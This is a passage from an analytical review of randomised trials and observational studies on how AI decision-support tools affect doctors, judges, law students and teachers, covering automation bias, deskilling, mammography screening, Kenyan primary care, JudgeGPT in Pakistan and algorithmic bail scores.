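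Written reasoning may be more useful. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that physicians who saw GPT-4's reasoning step by step were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard output. The gain was in overall accuracy, so these physicians may not have caught more of GPT-4's errors. A fluent argument for a wrong answer can also mislead, much as sources did in the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues when they seemed to support CORA's mistakes.

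Reviewers could also write down their own answer before they see the tool's. Chanda's doctors did this and still gave up some correct answers when CORA was wrong. They might have done worse if they had seen CORA's answer first, but no group saw it first. Everett and colleagues varied the order but planted no errors. A proper test would vary the order and plant errors in the same experiment.

The Pakistani doctors were still susceptible to the tool's errors after training. All of them had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it.

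Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the vignettes contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The researchers averaged ratings from three LLMs of different model families to get each accuracy rating. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

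This is the most promising result for any of these remedies, but the warnings gave doctors a second opinion from three other AI systems, so software did part of the checking. An error that researchers write into a recommendation may also be easier for other models to detect than a natural one, because models trained on similar text may share the misconception that causes a natural error.

Requiring reviewers to correct the errors they flag can make them less engaged. This happened in *Bias in the loop*, an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Professionals may behave differently, but hospital staff have a reason to agree with a tool if every disagreement means extra work.

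### Colonoscopy after three months with AI

A reviewer also needs the skill to do the task without the tool. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of deskilling. In late 2021, four Polish clinics installed software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. As part of a larger randomised trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

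The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months after, on days when it was switched off. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the software arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

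| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 points had a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Detection with the software on was no better than before the software was introduced.

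The comparison is before-and-after, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, almost twice as many as in the first. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the reason for referral is missing from the records for more than a third of patients in each period.

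Busier doctors may also have hurried. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Zhou also doubts that the statistical adjustment removed all the differences between the two groups of patients.

Chance may have exaggerated the fall in detection at some clinics. Detection dropped most at the two clinics that started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. The average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

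If the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that gradual change over time is unlikely to explain the fall, because the skills of such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. The same argument counts against the software having eroded their skills. The paper also cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy images when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who has grown used to waiting for the marker may look less carefully when it is off. The effect on the patient is the same, but a clinic could probably restore attention faster than skill.

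Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that deskilling has no established remedy.

### Law students who started with AI

Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz (2026) expected to find a similar loss in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, but found the opposite. They randomly assigned about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota to start an assignment with or without Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The assignment was about an unfamiliar area of property law, and Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out its four parts:

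1. Students had 75 minutes to write a memo explaining the rule that emerged from five legal sources. Only one group could use Gemini.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without Gemini or the sources.
3. They had an hour to apply the rule to a client's problem, again without Gemini, but could consult their own first memo.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

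Students who started with Gemini wrote first memos that were 50 to 70 percent better than those of students who started without it, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They understood the law at least as well as the other group in the second part and did better in the third. Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the later advantage disappears after allowing for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that Gemini helped students understand the rule and that they retained this understanding.

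Students had their first memo beside them during the third part, so a simpler possible explanation is that those who had used Gemini were working from better notes. The closed-book questions are a cleaner test of what students had learned, and they provide evidence that Gemini did not harm comprehension, but not that it helped.

A reader of Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that students without AI had too little time to absorb the sources. One of the researchers replied that the packet was only 12 pages and that these students used 69 of the 75 minutes on average. That average does not rule out the objection, since many students must have used nearly all their time.

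The instructions probably mattered too. The researchers told students to read the sources, check Gemini's summary against them and ask it follow-up questions. A student who pasted the packet into Gemini and submitted its output might have learned much less.

When students revised their memos with Gemini, weak memos improved but strong ones tended to get worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students failed to notice when Gemini made a precise sentence vaguer, which would mean that capable writers missed a tool's errors in their own work. Some of the decline may be chance, because a memo that scores unusually well once will tend to score lower on a second marking. The study had no group that revised without AI, so it is unclear how much of the decline was chance.

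Another experiment found that the benefits of early help can last. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study a new topic with or without AI. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. Students took both tests without AI, according to a later version of the paper. Part of the gain came from students spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

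### Learning a subject and keeping a skill

The Polish and American results could both be right. The students were learning something new over a few hours or days, and AI helped them find and organise it. The Polish doctors had learned their skill decades earlier, and the software took over part of the searching that kept it in practice. Schwarcz says his trial cannot show the long-term effects of using AI, which he considers the greater danger. As a teacher, he mainly wants students to become able to learn any area of law, and one assignment cannot show whether years of AI summaries would weaken that ability.

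A better study would follow both beginners and experienced professionals for months. Researchers could randomly assign some endoscopists to use the software every day and others to work without it, then ask all of them to find polyps in the same recorded examinations without AI. This would remove the differences in patients and workload that make the Polish figures hard to interpret. The researchers could repeat the test after the first group had gone several weeks without the software. If that group's detection rate recovered within days, the doctors had probably stopped concentrating, but if recovery took months of practice, they had lost some skill.

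## Randomised trials in clinics, courts and classrooms

To find out how a tool affects patients, defendants or pupils, researchers have to randomise its use in real decisions. Randomising patients would be simplest, but clinicians may apply what they learn from the tool to patients in the group without it. Many trials therefore randomise the professionals and analyse each one's patients as a cluster. Researchers also name a *primary outcome* in advance, the result that will serve as the main test, so that they cannot choose the most flattering result afterwards.

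### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most patients on their own. The company's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green light if it has no concerns, yellow if it has advice, and red if it finds a serious problem. The officer may ignore the advice.

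Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The officers saw 9,691 patients in the trial between April and July 2025. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and two family doctors reviewed each reported event.

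Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction of the difference could reverse because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients but only 401 of the control group's. If patients at such clinics did worse for unrelated reasons, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a clear effect. The adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

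The notes did improve. Family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74 percent higher in the AI group, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71 percent higher.

An earlier study at Penda also found that clinicians made better decisions with AI Consult. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the paper,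 so the later trial, with its independent panel and blinded follow-up, is stronger evidence. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but did not help design or analyse the later trial.

Both studies judged decisions from written notes. AI Consult pointed out gaps in the notes, and the software let officers copy its suggestions into them, so a doctor reading those notes may give credit for care that was merely better described. Agweyu and colleagues also checked some specific actions, which changed much less. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 percent of adults with the tool and 5.5 percent without it, and correct antibiotic use did not clearly differ. The antibiotic check covered only 315 patients with a fever, too few to detect a modest improvement.

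### From a better decision to a healthier patient

Good advice from a tool helps a patient only if the clinician follows it and the patient would otherwise have done worse. In Kenya, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 20 percent of the alerts fully, 57 percent partly and 23 percent not at all. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 28 percent of cases. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, doctors similarly left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions.

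Many patients also recover despite a mistake. Infections and fevers were the most common complaints in the trial, and many clear up without treatment. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

The earlier study's figures suggest that the effect on patients might be small. Korom and colleagues calculated that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits, or 55 per 1,000. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, preventing them would avoid about three failures per 1,000 patients, lowering the failure rate from 2.0 to 1.7 percent.

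A standard formula estimates how many patients a trial needs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from rate *p₁* to rate *p₂*:

patients per group ≈ 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The formula for sample size divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so small effects need very large trials. Patients of the same officer also tend to have similar results, which Agweyu and colleagues assumed would raise the number of patients needed by half.

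| Fall in treatment failures | Patients needed in both groups together |
|---|---|
| From 2.0 to 1.0 percent | about 7,000 |
| From 2.0 to 1.7 percent | about 95,000 |

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving and set a target of 9,000 patients to allow for dropouts, so the trial was very likely to miss an effect of the size in the example. Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

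The trial makes a large benefit within two weeks unlikely, but a small one is still possible and might be worth paying for. The model cost four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. The researchers added this comparison after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### Swedish mammograms and the second reader

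Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. In a trial of about 106,000 women, software decided which scans still needed both of them. The hospital's image system randomly assigned each woman's scan to one of the two procedures after she had been screened. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI-supported procedure worked:

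1. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans fell on each score.
2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see every score. For scans scoring 8 or more, they first looked at the images unaided and then saw the software's marks on suspicious areas.
4. The software flagged the riskiest 1 percent. The radiologists had instructions to call these women back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

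The software removed the second opinion from about nine scans in ten. For the riskiest 1 percent, a radiologist needed a reason to override its output. A radiologist still read every scan, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

The table combines figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and a doctor diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

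| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (primary outcome) | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support reduced the number of mammogram readings by 44 percent. The trial was designed mainly to show that this saving would not increase interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, by more than 20 percent. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported procedure passed because the upper end of that interval was below 1.20. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the result as a 12 percent reduction in later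 diagnoses, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or in the interval. The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer in the interval. Because women were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would have come to light only after the interval or would never have caused trouble. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, but finding the first kind early may save lives, while finding the second leads to needless treatment.

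A rough calculation can count only the cancers that would have come to light by the end of the screening interval. It assumes that each group had 355 of these, which is the total in the control group. The AI-supported procedure missed 82, so it found 273, or 77 percent. That is three percentage points better than two radiologists, instead of nearly seven without this adjustment. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is what early detection should find. The next rounds of screening will provide a better test, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if the software found them early.

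The trial compared two complete procedures, so it does not show how much the software's marks, its scores or its choice of readers each contributed. It also did not test the policy Agarwal and colleagues calculated for chest X-rays, in which software would read some images alone. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists. The results do support replacing the second radiologist for most scans, at least with experienced readers and the equipment used in the trial.

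### A certified tool that saved only time

Regulators can certify diagnostic software without evidence that it makes doctors more accurate. European regulators have cleared Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based tool, for medical diagnosis, according to RheumNow. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues tested it in the ALLIANCE trial (2026), in which 82 doctors from seven hospitals diagnosed difficult written rheumatology cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to use either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources, and the primary outcome was whether a doctor's leading diagnosis matched the published one.

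Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the results before and after the doctors consulted their assigned resources.

| | Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before consulting | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct after consulting | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Doctors' accuracy rose by half when they used Prof. Valmed, but the control group did just as well with an ordinary search, though it took them more than twice as long. Without a control group, the gain would have appeared to come from the tool. Working alone, the tool was right in 33.3 percent of cases, according to ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease*, so doctors who used it were on average no more accurate than the tool itself.

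Saving almost two minutes per case could help patients in a busy clinic if doctors spent the time on examinations or saw more people, but a trial with written cases cannot measure whether they would do either.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

Saving time is also the main promise of AI for Pakistan's judges, who had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024. JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, answers judges' questions by searching about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and cites the passages it uses. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The table shows how much more the first two groups used the tool than the control group, which had no access to it.

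| Group | Judges | Additional logins per judge | Additional prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with training in its use | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT with a general course on law and technology | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | – | – |

These comparisons are strong evidence that judges use a tool more when someone teaches them how. The evidence on court output is weaker, because court records count cases by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated what share of each district's judges belonged to the first group to receive JudgeGPT and training, in March 2024. They then checked whether districts with a larger share closed more cases by the end of that year, compared with earlier years. In the median district, where about 20 percent of judges had received both, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent.

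This estimate compares districts, not JudgeGPT users with the control group, who took their course in early 2025, after the period that the court figures cover. Judges volunteered for the programme, so a district with many volunteers might have been improving its procedures in other ways at the same time. Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with larger and smaller shares looked similar beforehand, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. They also added the court records to their plan after registering the trial.

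The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If 20 percent of a district's judges produced the whole 6.3 percent increase, and they had previously closed an average number of cases, each must have closed about 31 percent more (6.3 ÷ 20). Yet trained judges logged in only about 60 times in the first 40 weeks, or three times a fortnight. A chatbot could save a lot of time on a long judgment, but a gain of nearly a third seems too large for so little use, so some of the increase probably had another cause. The researchers' estimate that JudgeGPT saves the courts $38.50 for every dollar spent relies on the same figure.

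Faster decisions could be worse, so the researchers looked at appeals. A typical increase in a district's share of trained judges was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 closed cases, a change of less than 1 percent. Mehmood and colleagues call this result suggestive because it fails their strictest statistical checks, but it is some evidence against a large rise in appeals.

They also had an LLM compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the course. It chose the later one in about 59 percent of pairs for judges with JudgeGPT and training, and 42 percent for the control group. The combined view of two Pakistani lawyers matched the LLM's choice about 71 percent of the time, and the lawyers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Judges submitted these judgments themselves as part of the course, so the sample may not represent everyday work.

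The chat records show that judges used nearly 60 percent of their prompts to ask JudgeGPT for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the point and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to assess the right decision, supply reasoning, or write an order with little guidance. Judges kept the final say in every case, but in this last group of prompts they were asking JudgeGPT to do part of the judging.

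### Bail in Dane County, with and without a score

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a risk score makes bail decisions more accurate, which court records of ordinary overrides cannot show. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and eight or so facts about their criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The county combines the scores with other considerations to recommend either cash bail or a *signature bond*, which releases the defendant without a deposit. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff numbered cases as they arrived and calculated scores for all of them, but the judge received the scores for only some, chosen effectively at random.

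In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who was then arrested for a new crime, or imposed cash bail on someone who would not have been arrested for one if released. Because of selective labels, nobody can count the second kind of error directly, but randomisation offers a way round this. The invented figures below show how this works for two groups of 1,000 defendants.

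| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 140 | 150 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 540 | 550 |
| Cash bail | 320 | 300 |

Let *N* be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge imposed unnecessary cash bail on *N* − 540 people without the score and *N* − 550 with it. The score therefore led to ten fewer unnecessary cash bails, whatever *N* is. It also led to ten more releases followed by an arrest, so the total number of errors did not change.

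In the real data, showing the judge the score did not significantly change either kind of error or the total. The judge departed from the recommendation in just over 30 percent of cases, and seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the average effect on decisions was negligible, although judges who saw the score were more lenient towards women.

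No group of defendants had their bail set by the score alone. When the tool would have released someone on whom the judge imposed cash bail, the outcome is unknown, and this gap does not cancel out when the tool is compared with the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate only a range from the tool's worst case to its best. Even so, they found that following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. The judge did better overall if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At every lower ratio they tried, the data did not show which was better. The LLM Llama 3 also made less accurate decisions than the judge, but stronger models have since replaced it.

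This result seems to conflict with the many studies in which formulas did at least as well as experts. One possible explanation is that the judge learned things at the hearing that were missing from the score. Another is that the county set its threshold for recommending cash bail too low, and the same scores might have done better with a higher one.

The researchers describe their analysis as an illustration of the method, based on interim data. The trial may also have understated the effect of the score, because judges saw it in some cases and could have applied what they learned from it to cases where it was hidden. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulations based on the Dane County data to show that judges' reactions to a trial's design can shift the estimated effect.

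A sister trial in four Utah counties should allow a fairer comparison between judges and software. According to *Triage Score* (2026), judges there made the first bail decision from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same police statements and other documents. A program could therefore work from the same information as the judge.

### Tutors and teachers

Education has fewer trials of tools for teachers than of chatbots for pupils. An influential 2024 trial tested Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to tutors during online maths lessons. Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford randomly assigned about 900 tutors, who taught 1,800 pupils, to work with or without it. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson. The gain was largest, at 9 points, for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, much as GPT-4 had helped the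 weakest law students most. Tutors with the tool also asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

Mastering a topic soon after a lesson is a more sensitive outcome than the treatment failure measured in Kenya, because it follows directly from what the tutor did and is common enough for a modest trial to detect a small change. But it doesn't show whether pupils remembered the topic months later.

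Another 2024 trial, funded by the English charity the Education Endowment Foundation, measured how long 259 science teachers at 68 secondary schools spent planning lessons. Those who had ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 31 percent less time, and reviewers found no difference in the quality of a sample of their materials. Prof. Valmed also made professionals faster while the quality of their work stayed about the same.

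In 2025, Google DeepMind and Eedi, a maths platform, reported a trial with 165 pupils at British secondary schools. An AI tutor called LearnLM drafted messages to pupils, and human tutors had to approve or edit each one. They approved 76 percent unchanged or with trivial edits. Pupils with LearnLM solved 66 percent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61 percent for those with a human tutor alone. The trial had no group in which LearnLM wrote to pupils without supervision, so it cannot show how much the tutors' checks contributed.

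### Benefits and harms that take longer to appear

A two-week follow-up can show whether a fever has gone, but not whether treatment for high blood pressure has prevented a stroke. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold might have cleared up within two weeks, and a trial like the one in Kenya could have recorded a successful treatment. Longer follow-up might also reveal harm, such as the loss of skill that Budzyń and colleagues suspected in Poland. In the study by Korom and colleagues, however, the share of visits in which the AI group's first notes triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent, early evidence that suggests clinicians were learning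 to avoid those mistakes.

Appeals are a poor measure of justice even over a long period. Litigants appeal if they can afford to and expect to win, so a wrong decision against a poor person may never be appealed. AI could also lower the appeal rate without making decisions fairer, because a clearly written judgment may persuade the loser to give up even when it is wrong. The rate at which higher courts reverse the decisions would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect those results to take several years. In the meantime, experienced judges could decide a random sample of the same cases from the files, without seeing the original judgment. These judges would sometimes disagree with each other too, so the useful test is whether they disagree more often with judges who had used JudgeGPT than with judges who had not.

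The Dane County analysis uses rearrest as its outcome, which does not capture how bail affects the defendant. A person who cannot pay cash bail may lose a job or a home while waiting in jail. The analysis counts every unnecessary cash bail as the same error, whether the defendant paid within an hour or stayed in jail until trial.

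## Case records and interviews from systems in use

Courts, hospitals and schools record almost every case they handle, so their records cover far more decisions than any controlled trial. But the records rarely include the reason someone followed or ignored a tool, and they often lack the outcome that would show whether the decision was right.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants before trial, and the police later rearrest 14 of them. The other 30 wait in jail, so the records can't show whether all, some or none of them would have committed new crimes if released. The records therefore can't show whether the judge chose well or jailed people needlessly.

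Selective labels make it hard to test an algorithm too. If an algorithm would have released ten of those 30, nobody can say how many of the ten would have reoffended. Researchers could guess from released defendants with similar files, but the judge may have detained the ten for a reason not in any file, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) avoided much of this problem by using differences in how many people judges release. The invented figures below show the idea for two judges who each see 100 similar defendants.

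| Who decides | Released | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 70 | 14 |
| Lenient judge | 90 | 20 |
| Algorithm, choosing among the lenient judge's 90 | 70 | 10 |

The researchers use the algorithm to rank the 90 people whom the lenient judge released by risk, then count the 20 riskiest as detained. That leaves 70, as many as the strict judge released. Because the lenient judge released all 70, the records show whether police rearrested each of them. Police rearrested ten, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 70, so the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

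Kleinberg and colleagues studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, using an algorithm that rated each defendant's risk from age, current charge and criminal record. They estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

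Comparing strict and lenient judges assumes that they see similar defendants, which is plausible where a rota decides who hears a case. This comparison can't test an algorithm that would release people whom even the lenient judges detained. For the headline figures, the researchers therefore had to use the behaviour of released defendants to estimate what similar jailed defendants would have done if released. The figures also assume that the algorithm decides alone, although in practice judges can overrule it.

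### Judges who override a bail score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied what happens when judges overrule an algorithm's recommendation. They analysed 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as prior arrests and recommends release or detention. Judges detained 12 percent of the defendants the tool recommended releasing, and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

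A judge might depart from the tool simply because she is more lenient than its designers, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how the 80 percent with the lowest scores would have behaved. Any gap in misconduct, defined as missing court or a new arrest, then reflects which people the judge released rather than how many.

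The researchers still needed to estimate how often jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. They plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the line to a judge who releases everyone. Many judges released nearly all defendants with low scores, so the line did not have to extend far for that group.

The misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher, on average, than it would have been if judges had followed the tool's ranking. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the published version of the paper. They also estimated that 69 percent of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. The standard error of that estimate is 14 percentage points, so the true share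 could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all judges.

Two averages suggest how badly the judges chose. Among the defendants they released, 15.9 percent missed court or had a new arrest. The estimate for all defendants, if judges had released everyone, was 14.7 percent. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, so the rate *x* for the detained 17 percent follows from:

0.83 × 15.9 + 0.17 × *x* = 14.7

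This gives an *x* of about 9 percent, which would mean that the people in jail were safer than the people the judges let out. The margin of error on the 14.7 percent allows an *x* of anything from zero to about 21 percent. Releasing everyone would have led to slightly more misconduct in total, 14.7 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13.2. But the figures provide no sign that judges were reserving jail for the most dangerous people.

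### How the better judges differed

The better and worse judges used the facts in the tool's formula in much the same way, so they differed in how they used everything else they knew. Judges who overrode the tool less often were not better, and neither were those with more experience. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

| | Judges who did worse | Judges who did better |
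|---|---|---|
| Defendants with no phone number or an out-of-state address | Released less often | Released more often |
| Defendants charged with violence against an adult, or with a warning from court staff | Released more often | Released less often |
| Cash bail | 9.9 points more often | – |
| Supervision before trial | – | 12.8 points more often |
| After someone else on release was arrested for a serious violent crime | Release rate fell by 5.6 points | No clear change |
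| Factors that judges rated as more important in a survey | Demographic facts such as race | Mental health, drug use and finances |

A missing phone number is a weak predictor of a defendant's risk, while the staff warnings do predict misconduct. The worse judges therefore gave too much weight to missing phone numbers and too little to the warnings. Their reaction to an arrest that had nothing to do with the new defendant is even harder to justify. Some judges told Esthappan that they feared news coverage, and that fear could produce this reaction.

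Better prediction may not fully explain the better judges' results. They also more often required treatment for drug or alcohol problems, which could prevent misconduct even if they judged the risk no differently from colleagues who set bail. The groups are also less distinct than they appear in the table. The better group includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the tool was below 90 percent, so some of its members probably did worse.

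These results look worse for judges than those of the Dane County trial, where following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decide from a written report before the hearing and rarely ask the defendant any questions. A judge who learns more at the hearing may have better reasons to override the tool. Overrides improve accuracy only in cases where the tool is usually wrong, and judges have few ways to spot those cases from a short report.

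Even judges who often override a tool are influenced by it. In the same city, release rates dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, although defendants just above and below that score differ little in risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone against a recommendation takes all the blame for a later crime, while one who follows it can share the blame. Whoever sets the score at which the recommendation changes can therefore affect who goes to jail without improving the tool's predictions.

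### Young offenders in Virginia

Bail judges in that city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Sentencing judges also have other aims, so it is harder to call their departures from a risk score mistakes.

In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of non-violent felonies such as theft, fraud and drug offences. The state wanted to keep those least likely to reoffend out of prison, and so save money without increasing crime. Judges could ignore the score. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024).

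Judges responded to the risk scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Part of the explanation is that judges kept giving young defendants lighter sentences despite their higher risk scores. Youth raises a defendant's score because it is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. But judges have long regarded it as a reason for mercy, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same theft.

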